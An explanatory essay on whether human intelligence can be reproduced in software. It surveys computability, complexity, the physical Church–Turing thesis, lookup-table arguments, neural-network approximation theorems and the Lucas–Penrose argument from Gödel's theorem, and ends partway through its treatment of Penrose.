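# Can human intelligence be reproduced in software, or is some part of it beyond computation?

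## What does the question mean, and where could an obstacle lie?

Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists still disagree about whether any set of instructions could make a digital computer do what a human mind does, a question older than the computer. Those who think it could mostly hold computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation, so a brain and a suitably programmed machine could carry out the same computation despite being made of different materials. Their opponents have argued that people solve problems no program can solve, that a program equal to a person would run too slowly to be useful, that nobody could ever find such a program, or that a program that behaved exactly like a person would still understand nothing. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. The further claim that nobody has built such a program yet is compatible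 with every view about whether anyone could.

### Four meanings of replication

Replicating human intelligence can mean matching what people can do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem, or learning a trade from a few lessons. It can also mean doing these things by the same process people use, understanding what one is doing, or being conscious while doing it.

The founders of artificial intelligence described their goal in two different ways. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes both descriptions from their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal opens with the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its last pages give a more modest aim, to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A chess program that searches millions of positions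 fits the second description, but we learn little from it about how a grandmaster thinks.

Behaviour is the easiest of the four to test. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Another standard is "human-level AI", or AGI, which usually means a system that can do the range of mental tasks people can do, but definitions differ over which people and which tasks.

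Whether a program could understand or be conscious is a separate question from whether it could behave intelligently. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) complains that critics of AI tend to blur the two. They declare a thinking machine impossible in principle, then support the claim with a list of things they say no computer will ever do, such as compose symphonies or fall in love. Aaronson asks what would follow if a program did all those things, and the answer helps sort the arguments. Critics who would then concede were making a prediction about behaviour, while the rest were objecting on other grounds, such as consciousness, which no theorem about what programs can output will settle.

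### What a program can compute

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow without judgement or ingenuity, like the schoolbook method for long multiplication. Mathematicians used algorithms for centuries without defining them. They needed a definition after David Hilbert asked in the 1920s for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given mathematical statement is true, because nobody could prove that no such procedure exists without first defining what counts as one.

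In 1936, Alan Turing defined computation in terms of an imaginary machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes it as having a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. These are its only operations, but with enough time such a machine can compute anything an ordinary program can. Turing also proved that some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can do the work of any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. The question is therefore about software, because one computer can do the work of any other if it has the right program.

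The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proposed independently, connects the machine to the person with pencil and paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" computation, where "effective" means roughly what "algorithm" meant above. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because "effective" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to define it has picked out the same set of computable tasks. An earlier version of the entry warned that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. The thesis covers what people can do by rote and leaves open whether that includes everything people do. It is also weaker than the physical Church–Turing thesis, the unproven claim that a computer can simulate every physical process.

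There are tasks that no Turing machine can do. The standard example is the halting problem, which course notes from the University of Washington (2025) define as deciding, from a program's source code and an input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run for ever. Suppose a program H always decides this correctly. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the code of any program, runs H to find out whether that program would stop with its own code as input, and does the opposite. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop; if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. Now suppose D is given its own code. If D stops, H must have output "runs for ever", which was wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have output "stops", which was also wrong. So every candidate for H fails on at least one case.

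No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But programs can settle many particular cases, and as far as anyone knows people cannot settle them all either. For example, a program a few lines long can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been unable to settle that conjecture since 1742. An uncomputable task is an obstacle to reproducing human intelligence in software only if people can do the task, so an argument based on one has to defend the claim that they can.

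### Computable but out of reach

A task can be computable but take too long to be practical. Aaronson takes an example from a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. No program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists, but a program can decide whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 symbols by trying every string up to that length. There are about 2<sup>1000</sup> such strings, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the search ended.

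Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, usually written n. When n is 100, a method that needs n<sup>3</sup> steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2<sup>n</sup> takes about 10<sup>30</sup>. At 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the pace of the largest supercomputers, the first method finishes in a trillionth of a second and the second in some 40,000 years. Better hardware hardly helps the second method, because a machine a thousand times faster could only manage a problem of size 110 in the same 40,000 years.

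Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, and intractable if no method does. This definition is a convention, and Aaronson concedes that it misclassifies some cases. For example, a method that took n<sup>10,000</sup> steps would count as efficient but be too slow to use. In practice, the convention has matched real difficulty well enough for computer scientists to rely on it.

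Many practical problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. A very large Sudoku, for example, seems much harder to fill in than to check. Computer scientists call the class of quickly checkable problems NP and the class of quickly solvable ones P. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all of NP. Almost every specialist believes that no such method exists, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

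NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size. The theorem about giant Sudokus doesn't stop people from solving the ones in newspapers. Applying the notion to a mind takes some work because it concerns problems that grow without limit, so anyone who calls human intelligence intractable must first specify what is growing. Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend Turing's test to conversations of any length, because human conversational capacity is finite.

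### Where an obstacle could lie

These distinctions make it possible to map the disagreement. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT, by the kind of limit each alleges. With small changes, his five kinds also apply to software in general. The last row adds the engineering view that there is no obstacle in principle.

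| Where the obstacle lies | The claim | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No program, however long it runs, can do what people do | No ordinary computer will ever match people |
| Tractability | A program exists but needs an unfeasible number of steps | Nobody could run it |
| Learnability | A fast enough program exists, but no method can learn it from a feasible amount of data | Training fails; writing the program or copying a brain might not |
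| Capacity | One kind of system cannot represent the program | Builders need another kind of system |
| Category | Human thought is not a computational matter | A program might copy the behaviour and still not think |
| Practice | Only hardware, data and know-how are missing | Nothing is ruled out |

Guerzhoy splits each of the first two kinds according to whether the critic asserts a limit, which requires a proof, or only suspects one. He counts the physicist Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem as an assertion of uncomputability, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor's worry about deciding which facts are relevant to a problem as a suspicion of intractability. A single text can make more than one kind of claim. Guerzhoy finds claims about category, capacity and learnability within a few paragraphs of each other in a 2023 newspaper essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors.

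Capacity arguments are the easiest to prove and the least general. A model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, by counting how often such sequences occur, cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, but that limit is specific to word-counting models. Large neural networks can in principle represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Guerzhoy therefore argues that people who say these networks lack some mechanism are usually claiming that the networks will not learn it from their data. He finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments reduce to this claim. One of his examples is a 2020 prediction by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that no model that learns from text alone could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, a larger model from the same year, appears to have refuted it.

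Aaronson relays a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program for human conversation might exist but take exponential effort to find, whether by learning from data or by any other method. The brain would then be easy enough to simulate with the right program, but no one would ever find that program.

Guerzhoy raises a difficulty for both this suggestion and the charge of intractability. On a physicalist view, the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human language. If producing such creatures is intractable on the assumption that P and NP differ, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially improbable happened on Earth. He thinks it is easier to doubt the assumption. Most readers could more simply doubt that the task was intractable. The argument doesn't apply to someone who rejects physicalism, and it is compatible with evolution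 having had more time and more organisms than any engineer will have.

Rapaport defends the engineering view, at least on whether reproducing intelligence is possible in principle. He reasons that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is uncomputable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable. This seems to describe the first row of the table accurately. But it relies on the absence of a disproof, and Rapaport sets aside physical limits. His argument also doesn't answer critics who accept that the program exists but deny that anyone will find it.

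### Descartes, Lovelace and Turing

René Descartes had stated a version of the problem by 1637, in passages from the *Discourse on Method* reprinted in the University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*. He accepted that a machine could be built to cry out when touched in a certain place, but he held that it could never arrange words in enough different ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest human being can. His second test concerned action. He called reason a "universal instrument", useful in every situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for one machine to hold enough arrangements for all the occasions of life. This argument is about the number of arrangements needed, and it assumes that each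 new action requires new parts. Universal machines removed that assumption because they need only a new program, which is easier to supply than new parts, but it was still unknown whether any program could pass his language test.

In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace cautioned that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would have been universal had he completed it, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Guerzhoy tentatively classifies this as an objection about uncomputability. Her wording fits the problem of finding the program at least as well, since she limits the machine to what *we know how* to order.

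In 1950, Turing addressed Lovelace's remark as one of nine objections to the idea that machines can think. He agreed that her evidence gave her no reason to credit the Engine with originality, but replied that if any digital machine can be original, the Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed. He added that machines constantly surprised him, and that people who think they can't do so wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also argued that the teacher of a learning machine would soon know little about what was going on inside it.

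Turing briefly dismissed two of the other objections. One was that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, and he answered that this sets an odd limit on God's power to give a soul to whatever He likes. The other was that thinking machines were too dreadful to believe in, and he thought people who felt this needed consolation more than refutation. He took telepathy far more seriously because he considered the statistical evidence for it overwhelming, though that evidence has not held up. He proposed using a "telepathy-proof room" for the test.

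The mathematical objection to machine intelligence starts from results like the undecidability of the halting problem, which show that for any given machine there are questions it must get wrong or leave unanswered. Turing accepted these results but pointed out that nobody had shown that the human intellect is free of such limits. A person may correctly answer a question that one particular machine cannot, but this does not show that the person can outdo all machines at once.

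Several objections concerned what machines lack. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until one wrote a sonnet out of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that by this standard nobody can know that anyone else thinks, and that an examiner who questioned the machine about its sonnet and got sensible answers would probably drop the demand. He admitted that consciousness was mysterious but denied that the mystery had to be solved before we could answer whether machines can think. Other critics listed things a machine would never do, such as be kind, have a sense of humour, or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing answered that they were generalising from the small, single-purpose machines they had met, and that little variety in a machine's behaviour just meant little storage.

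Another objection held that people cannot be machines because no rulebook covers every circumstance of life. Turing agreed that no such rulebook exists, but he replied that laws of nature could still govern what people do, even without rules that they consciously follow. Such laws can be very hard to detect from outside. To illustrate this, he described a small program he had written that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from watching it.

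The remaining objection was that nerve impulses vary continuously, while a digital machine moves in separate steps. A small error in the size of an impulse can change what the next neuron does. Turing replied with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but if asked for the value of pi, it could choose at random among values close to 3.14 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. That is enough for the imitation game, which requires only the right sort of answer. It does not establish that a digital computer could follow the workings of a particular brain, because that depends on the physics of brains.

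## Why think a computer could do whatever a brain does?

The best-known argument that a computer could do whatever a brain does starts from physics. A brain is a physical object, so the laws of physics determine what it will do, or at least how likely it is to do each thing. A computer can work out what those laws imply for any physical object, so it could work out what a brain would do. If engineers fed the computer the signals that eyes and ears send and connected its output to a voice and hands, it would behave as a person does.

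The argument depends mostly on its premise about computers, which requires a form of the physical Church–Turing thesis. The original Church–Turing thesis isn't enough, because it covers only what people can work out by rote. People usually cite the physicist David Deutsch's form of the physical thesis.

### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch started from the observation that physical objects carry out every computation. A column in Quanta Magazine (2015) illustrates this with a person multiplying on an abacus and a silicon chip running a flight simulator, which have little in common except obeying the same laws of physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), Deutsch turned the observation into a principle: "Every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated by a universal model computing ..."

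Finitely realizable systems include anything on which someone could do an experiment, so they include brains. A machine operates by finite means if each of its steps takes at least some minimum time, involves only a finite part of the machine, and follows a rule that someone could write down in full. A simulation is perfect if nobody could tell the machine from the system by experiment. If someone prepared the two in corresponding ways and took corresponding measurements, each possible result would have the same probability for both.

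A Turing machine operates by finite means but cannot meet this standard. In classical physics, a particle's position can be any number on a continuous scale, and there are more such numbers than finite strings of symbols. Most starting positions therefore have no exact description that the machine could use, and it can only approximate them. Deutsch proposed a quantum computer, whose memory units can hold continuously varying blends of 0 and 1. He proved that such a machine could perfectly simulate any realizable system whose quantum description needs only finitely many basic states. He also cited work on black holes which suggests that anything inside a boundary of finite area is such a system.

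The quantum computer in this argument cannot solve the halting problem. Deutsch showed that it computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. Aaronson adds that using a quantum machine instead of an ordinary one changes the running time by at most an exponential factor, which matters a great deal for speed but does not affect what can be computed.

A weaker version is more useful for ordinary software. Copeland and Shagrir (2019) state it in *The Church-Turing Thesis: Logical Limit or Breachable Barrier?* as the thesis that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. This is probably enough for brains, because brains are noisy. A person who hears the same question twice won't produce exactly the same nerve impulses both times. A simulation with errors smaller than that noise might diverge from what the person actually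 went on to say, but it would still produce something the person could have said.

Copeland and Shagrir also distinguish three strengths of the physical thesis. The modest form covers only physical systems that compute, so it helps only those who already believe the brain computes. The bold form is that a computer can simulate any physical process. The "super-bold" form adds that a computer can calculate every physical aspect of any system's behaviour, including what it will eventually do. The argument about brains requires only that the bold form hold for brains. A computer can imitate another program step by step even though no general method can determine whether that program will ever stop. Similarly, a computer might simulate a person's thinking from day to day even if some questions about where that thinking would end up had no computable answer.

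One partial result favours the thesis. Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, analysed physical assemblies that are discrete and deterministic. According to Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, his analysis supports the claim that all such assemblies are computable, given certain physical limits. But brains are not obviously discrete or deterministic, so the argument about them still depends on the general principle.

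### Three objections from Landgrebe and Smith

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), computer scientist Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith reject the argument from physics without placing the mind outside physics. They call themselves strict materialists. They also argue that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can adequately model a living mind, but their objections to the argument from physics can be judged separately from that claim.

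Copeland and Shagrir object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that physics provides only incomplete models of nature outside artificial or idealised settings. Deutsch agreed that it was a conjecture, and wrote that the question of whether it holds in nature "must remain open" until physicists better understand the universe. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute. Nobody could check that every one of the infinitely many possible programs fails to simulate a given system, but a well-tested theory that contradicted the principle would count against it. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that any real process is beyond computation, but they think it is too early to rule one out.

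This objection does bear on what is possible in principle. If the brain depends on a process that no computer can simulate, as Penrose has proposed, the argument fails. Until someone shows that the brain depends on such a process, the argument's premise is unproven but not refuted.

Landgrebe and Smith next object that nobody could know enough about a brain to simulate its physics. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time t according to the operator U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup>, where ħ is a constant and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of the system's parts. Applying this to a brain would require knowing H and the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could make the measurements. Even if each particle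 had only two possible states, an ordinary computer would need a list of 2 to the power of 10<sup>26</sup> numbers to fully describe their joint state.

That would rule out building an artificial mind by simulating a brain particle by particle. But the argument from physics was about whether a suitable program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, so their objection is about practice. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) similarly argued that their earlier book showed only that the task is practically impossible with current mathematics. Their objection also assumes that a simulation must model individual particles. Engineers can calculate the lift on a wing without tracking air molecules, and whether brains allow a similar shortcut is a question for neuroscience.

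Their last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. It would reproduce only one course of events, which in the systems they have in mind is a poor guide to others. This is true, but real brains can't predict an open environment either. People manage by responding to events as they happen, and a simulated brain with working senses could do the same. The objection does show that nobody could use a simulated brain cut off from the world to forecast what the original will say next March, since that depends on whom the original meets before then. But it gives no reason to think the simulation would be less intelligent.

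### A table of every conversation

Another argument uses no premise about brains. Aaronson notes that people judge each other to be conscious quickly, sometimes within seconds. He generously assumes that two people could exchange up to 10<sup>20</sup> bits before one had enough evidence to judge the other conscious. That is enough for a century of conversation at 30 billion bits a second. A hypothetical table lists every possible conversation history up to that limit and, beside each one, what a particular person would say or do next. A program with this table could pass the Turing test by looking up the conversation so far and giving the reply beside it.

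The table would be enormous. There are 30<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1477</sup>, possible conversations of just 1,000 characters (perhaps 200 words) typed with 30 symbols. Aaronson cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process could involve more than about 10<sup>122</sup> bits, so even at one bit per entry the table would be more than 10<sup>1350</sup> times too big for the observable universe.

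Still, the table is finite, and a program can contain any finite table. Computability theory ignores size, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense, even if nobody knows how to fill in the table. A program that prints the correct verdict on Goldbach's conjecture exists in the same sense, because one program prints "true", another prints "false", and one of them is right. Aaronson concludes that if there is a fundamental obstacle to computers passing the Turing test, it does not come from computability. This would hold even if people thought with immaterial souls, because the table only has to reproduce their replies.

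John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, mentioned this device in passing in 1956, before Aaronson used it, and the philosopher Ned Block later worked it out in detail. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the Turing test as a definition of intelligence. He imagined a recording of every possible conversation of a fixed length in which one party's remarks are all sensible. The machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with what the judge has typed and plays back the next remark. It would pass the test, yet Block thought it plainly had no intelligence. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside whatever produces it. Block and Aaronson can both be right, because Aaronson needs only the claim that the machine would behave like a person, which Block grants.

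Penrose had considered the difficulty in *Shadows of the Mind*. In the passage Aaronson quotes, he replies that we could just as well imagine computers filled with false theorems, or with random mixtures of true and false ones, and asks how we would know which to trust. He says his arguments do not rule out an effective simulation of a conscious mathematician's output, since a computer might get everything right by chance, though the odds against it are absurd. In his view, the real issue is how anyone decides which mathematical statements are true, and the table does not explain that.

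Aaronson calls this a retreat. Penrose had offered a test that people could pass and computers could not, and now he wants to look inside the computer to see whether it understands its answers. Aaronson asks why Penrose would bring in computability theory if understanding is what matters, since the theory deals only with whether a machine exists that gives the right outputs.

Aaronson's criticism seems fair, though Penrose is right that the table explains nothing about mathematical insight. Penrose could also object that a mathematician can in principle handle infinitely many statements, which no finite table could hold. But that claim concerns an ideal mathematician with unlimited time and paper, and no actual person's output could establish it.

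Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have given a better reply by conjecturing that the giant table is essentially the best any program can do. Every program able to pass the test would then need time, memory or length that grew exponentially with the length of the test. A program equal to a person would exist, but no computer in the observable universe could run it. Aaronson finds no compelling evidence for this conjecture and sees little hope of proving it, since mathematicians have not proved that P and NP differ. Anyone who adopts it has given up the claim that human conversation is uncomputable and is arguing only about the time, memory or program length needed.

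### What neural networks can represent

Some people draw a similar conclusion from theorems about neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved that even a very simple network can approximate a vast range of functions. The network takes a list of numbers x and computes g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b). It combines the inputs using a table of weights A, shifts the results by b, passes each one through a fixed curve σ, and combines the outputs using further weights C. The numbers that pass through σ are the network's hidden units.

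To see how this works with a single input, suppose σ is an S-shaped curve, so that a hidden unit outputs nearly 0 below some threshold and nearly 1 above it. Subtracting one such unit from another with a slightly lower threshold leaves a bump, close to 1 between the thresholds and close to 0 elsewhere. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights, side by side, will trace any continuous curve as closely as we like. The general theorem covers any number of inputs and any σ that is continuous and not a polynomial. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network of this form stays within that margin of the function over the whole range.

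So if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this removes one possible obstacle, but they point out that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. The theorem as stated here also sets no limit on the number of hidden units, so the network could be as impractical as Aaronson's table.

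The theorem also assumes a fixed function to approximate. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour is one, because people and their surroundings keep changing. A defender can reply by making the whole history of a conversation part of the input, as Aaronson does. A person who answers the same question differently on different days is then responding to different inputs, so the function is still fixed. This answers the doubt about whether a fixed function can represent human behaviour, but it helps less with training, because the histories that matter next year may look unlike any in the data.

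### Who has to prove what?

Rapaport thinks sceptics often list the hard things a machine would have to do, show that no known method can do them, and conclude that no method ever will. This argument assumes, without saying so, that nobody will find another method. He points out that before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, physicists could have argued in the same way that planetary motion was beyond understanding. Barry Smith has compared optimism about finding such a method to a belief in perpetual motion. Rapaport answers that we have independent arguments against perpetual-motion machines, but that it is in dispute whether we have any against AI.

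Rapaport sees no reason at present to believe that some part of thinking is uncomputable. He would accept only a logical or mathematical proof, and none has won general acceptance. But he also admits that such a proof needs an exact definition of the task, and "thinking" has none, so it may be impossible to prove that thinking in general is uncomputable. Critics would first have to pick out some essential part of thinking and define it exactly. If they might be unable to produce a proof even if they were right, the lack of one is weaker evidence than it seems. The same vagueness rules out a proof that thinking is computable, and Rapaport accepts that support for this claim has to build up gradually, as researchers write programs for one mental ability after another.

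Who has the burden of proof therefore depends on the claim. Since a lookup table could in principle reproduce any conversation of limited length, a critic who still says that no program can do what people do has to name an ability without such a limit and show that people have it. Turing proved mathematically, for example, that no program can solve the halting problem, but showing that people can solve it would require evidence about people.

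Deutsch described how such evidence might work for a physical device. Suppose a theory predicts that the device can tell, for any program, whether that program will ever stop. Anyone could test this by running the programs the device classed as endless, and a single one that stopped would refute the theory. If none did, and the theory's other predictions held up, physicists would have grounds to believe it. Rapaport is therefore too strict in allowing only logical and mathematical arguments, since a well-tested theory of the brain could also count against his view.

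People who say that a computer could simulate a brain also have to support their claim. Nobody has yet found a physical process that a computer cannot simulate, which is good evidence but not proof. Those who predict that engineers will build such a program have much more to show, because a program can exist without anyone being able to find it or afford to run it.

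## Does Gödel's theorem show that people can do what no program can?

Recognising mathematical truth is the best-known candidate for an ability that people have and programs lack. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem to argue that, for any machine, a mind can see the truth of some statement that the machine cannot prove. Roger Penrose later developed the argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas was right then computationalism is false, and nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by the argument but disagree about what is wrong with it.

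### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a program to check whether something is a proof. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe adding and multiplying whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition, because a consistent system can still prove something false.

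Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers. Gödel assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so a statement about numbers could also be read as a statement about proofs. This let him construct, for any such system F, a sentence G(F) that is true exactly when F has no proof of G(F). If F proved G(F), it would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, because F can check its own proofs. But that is equivalent to the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G(F), and G(F) is true.

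The second theorem is that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove that it was consistent, it could then prove G(F), which we have just seen it cannot do. A stronger system may still be able to prove that F is consistent. Cheng gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on for higher orders.

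These theorems apply to programs because we can treat whatever arithmetical statements a program prints as the theorems of a formal system.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetical statements it can produce are the theorems of some formal system F.
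2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true. (This assumes that the person knows F is consistent. If F is meant to be a model of that same person, it assumes that people are consistent and know that they are.)
4. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
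5. This holds for any machine that anyone could specify, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Lucas could have used the halting problem, which is easier to explain and is directly about machines. In a retrospective also called *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he preferred Gödel's theorem because it brings in truth. The theorem shows both that the system cannot prove the Gödel sentence and that the sentence is true.

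Turing objected that nobody can beat all machines at once, and Lucas replied that he didn't need to. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, must first name one definite machine as the model of a mind. Lucas then finds something that this machine cannot do. If he can do this whichever machine the mechanist names, no machine is an adequate model. This is a good answer to Turing, but it requires Lucas to succeed against every machine, so it relies heavily on step 3.

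### Does anyone know that the machine is consistent?

Gödel's proof establishes only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove that conditional too, as the second theorem showed. The person outdoes the machine only if they know that F is in fact consistent. Lucas recognized this difficulty and accepted that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency and that at best we can call it consistent "provided we are".

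Cheng discusses a result from the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski that shows how serious this is. Suppose Lucas plays the game by a rule that a program could carry out, and that, given a description of any consistent machine, the rule produces a sentence the machine cannot prove. Then Lucas's answers, taken together, are inconsistent. A program M could apply his rule to every machine in turn and print all the answers. If the answers were consistent, M would be a consistent machine, so the rule would produce a sentence that M could not print. But M prints every answer the rule produces, so it would print that sentence too.

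Lucas could reply that he recognises consistent machines in a way no program could copy. No program can sort all the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones, so anyone who could do this reliably would be doing something no program can. But Lucas would then be assuming that people can do something uncomputable, which his argument was supposed to prove.

Another objection is that people are not consistent. Mathematicians make mistakes, and a program that makes mistakes could match them without being the kind of system Gödel's theorem covers. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay written against computationalism, gives Penrose's reply that people can usually correct their errors by thinking again. On this view, the argument should be about what mathematicians would settle on after correcting themselves, which is much more plausibly consistent.

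But programs can also correct themselves. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would adopt unproved conjectures as axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine either chooses at random, which makes it a poor imitation of intelligence, or follows rules, in which case we can find a Gödel sentence for it.

Proving that self-correcting machines have limits takes more mathematics than Lucas had available. In *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, Savelyev (2022) studied programs that can assert a statement and later withdraw it, focusing on the statements that such a program asserts and never again withdraws. There may be no program that can list these statements, because nobody can tell by watching which assertions will last, and in that case Gödel's original theorems do not apply. Savelyev proved versions that do, so a self-correcting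 machine also misses some truths, but these versions require a stronger condition than consistency, called 1-consistency. A system is 1-consistent if it never proves that some number has a checkable property while also proving, of each number in turn, that it lacks the property. Lucas was therefore right that these machines have limits, but to take advantage of one, a person would have to know more about the machine than that it was consistent.

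### Adding consistency again and again

If the person's only advantage over the machine is a belief that the machine is consistent, we could add that belief to the machine as an axiom. Suppose we start with Peano arithmetic and call it F<sub>0</sub>. In the first round, a person accepts that F<sub>0</sub> is consistent and concludes that G(F<sub>0</sub>) is true. We add "F<sub>0</sub> is consistent" to the axioms and call the result F<sub>1</sub>. F<sub>0</sub> already proves "if F<sub>0</sub> is consistent, then G(F<sub>0</sub>)", so F<sub>1</sub> proves G(F<sub>0</sub>). But F<sub>1</sub> has its own Gödel sentence, G(F<sub>1</sub>), which it cannot prove.

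In the second round, the person accepts that F<sub>1</sub> is consistent and so accepts G(F<sub>1</sub>). We add "F<sub>1</sub> is consistent" to F<sub>1</sub> to get F<sub>2</sub>, which proves G(F<sub>1</sub>) but not G(F<sub>2</sub>). We did the same thing in both rounds, so a short program can repeat it to get F<sub>3</sub>, F<sub>4</sub> and so on, and print all their theorems.

Lucas anticipated this and called it giving the machine a "Goedelizing operator". He pointed out that a machine with the operator is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, which a person could again see to be true. That is correct, but we could then add that sentence to the program as well, and the exchange could go on forever. Lucas thought the mind could always answer the mechanist, but it can do so only because the mechanist has to specify a machine first. If Lucas had to begin by explaining how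 he decides which systems to trust, the mechanist could write a program that made the same decisions, unless no program could make them, which is again what Lucas needs to prove.

The rounds can also lead to a contradiction even when the starting theory is consistent. Let T be Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The extra axiom is presumably false, but it produces no contradiction, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So T is consistent. However, T contains all of Peano arithmetic, so T also proves that T is inconsistent. Anyone who correctly judged T to be consistent and added that as an axiom would get a contradiction in the first round. Cheng shows that 1-consistency is enough to keep every later round consistent, but that assuming it is stronger than assuming all the consistency statements it would justify. To keep beating the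 machine, a person therefore has to know more at the start than Lucas mentions.

### Penrose's two arguments

In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers found two separate arguments in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He thought the second was more interesting and had been widely ignored.

Penrose's first argument is close to Lucas's. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes its conclusion, which is that mathematicians do not establish truths by any method they could know to be sound. If they knew a method was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, which the method could never establish. Mathematicians might still be machines if their method were unsound, or if it were sound but too complicated for them to know that it is. Penrose rejected the second possibility because mathematicians believe that they are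 following reasons they understand, and he thought their procedures should therefore all be knowable. The step from understanding the reasons to knowing the procedure seems weak to me, because a mathematician can check every line of a proof without knowing how their brain does the checking.

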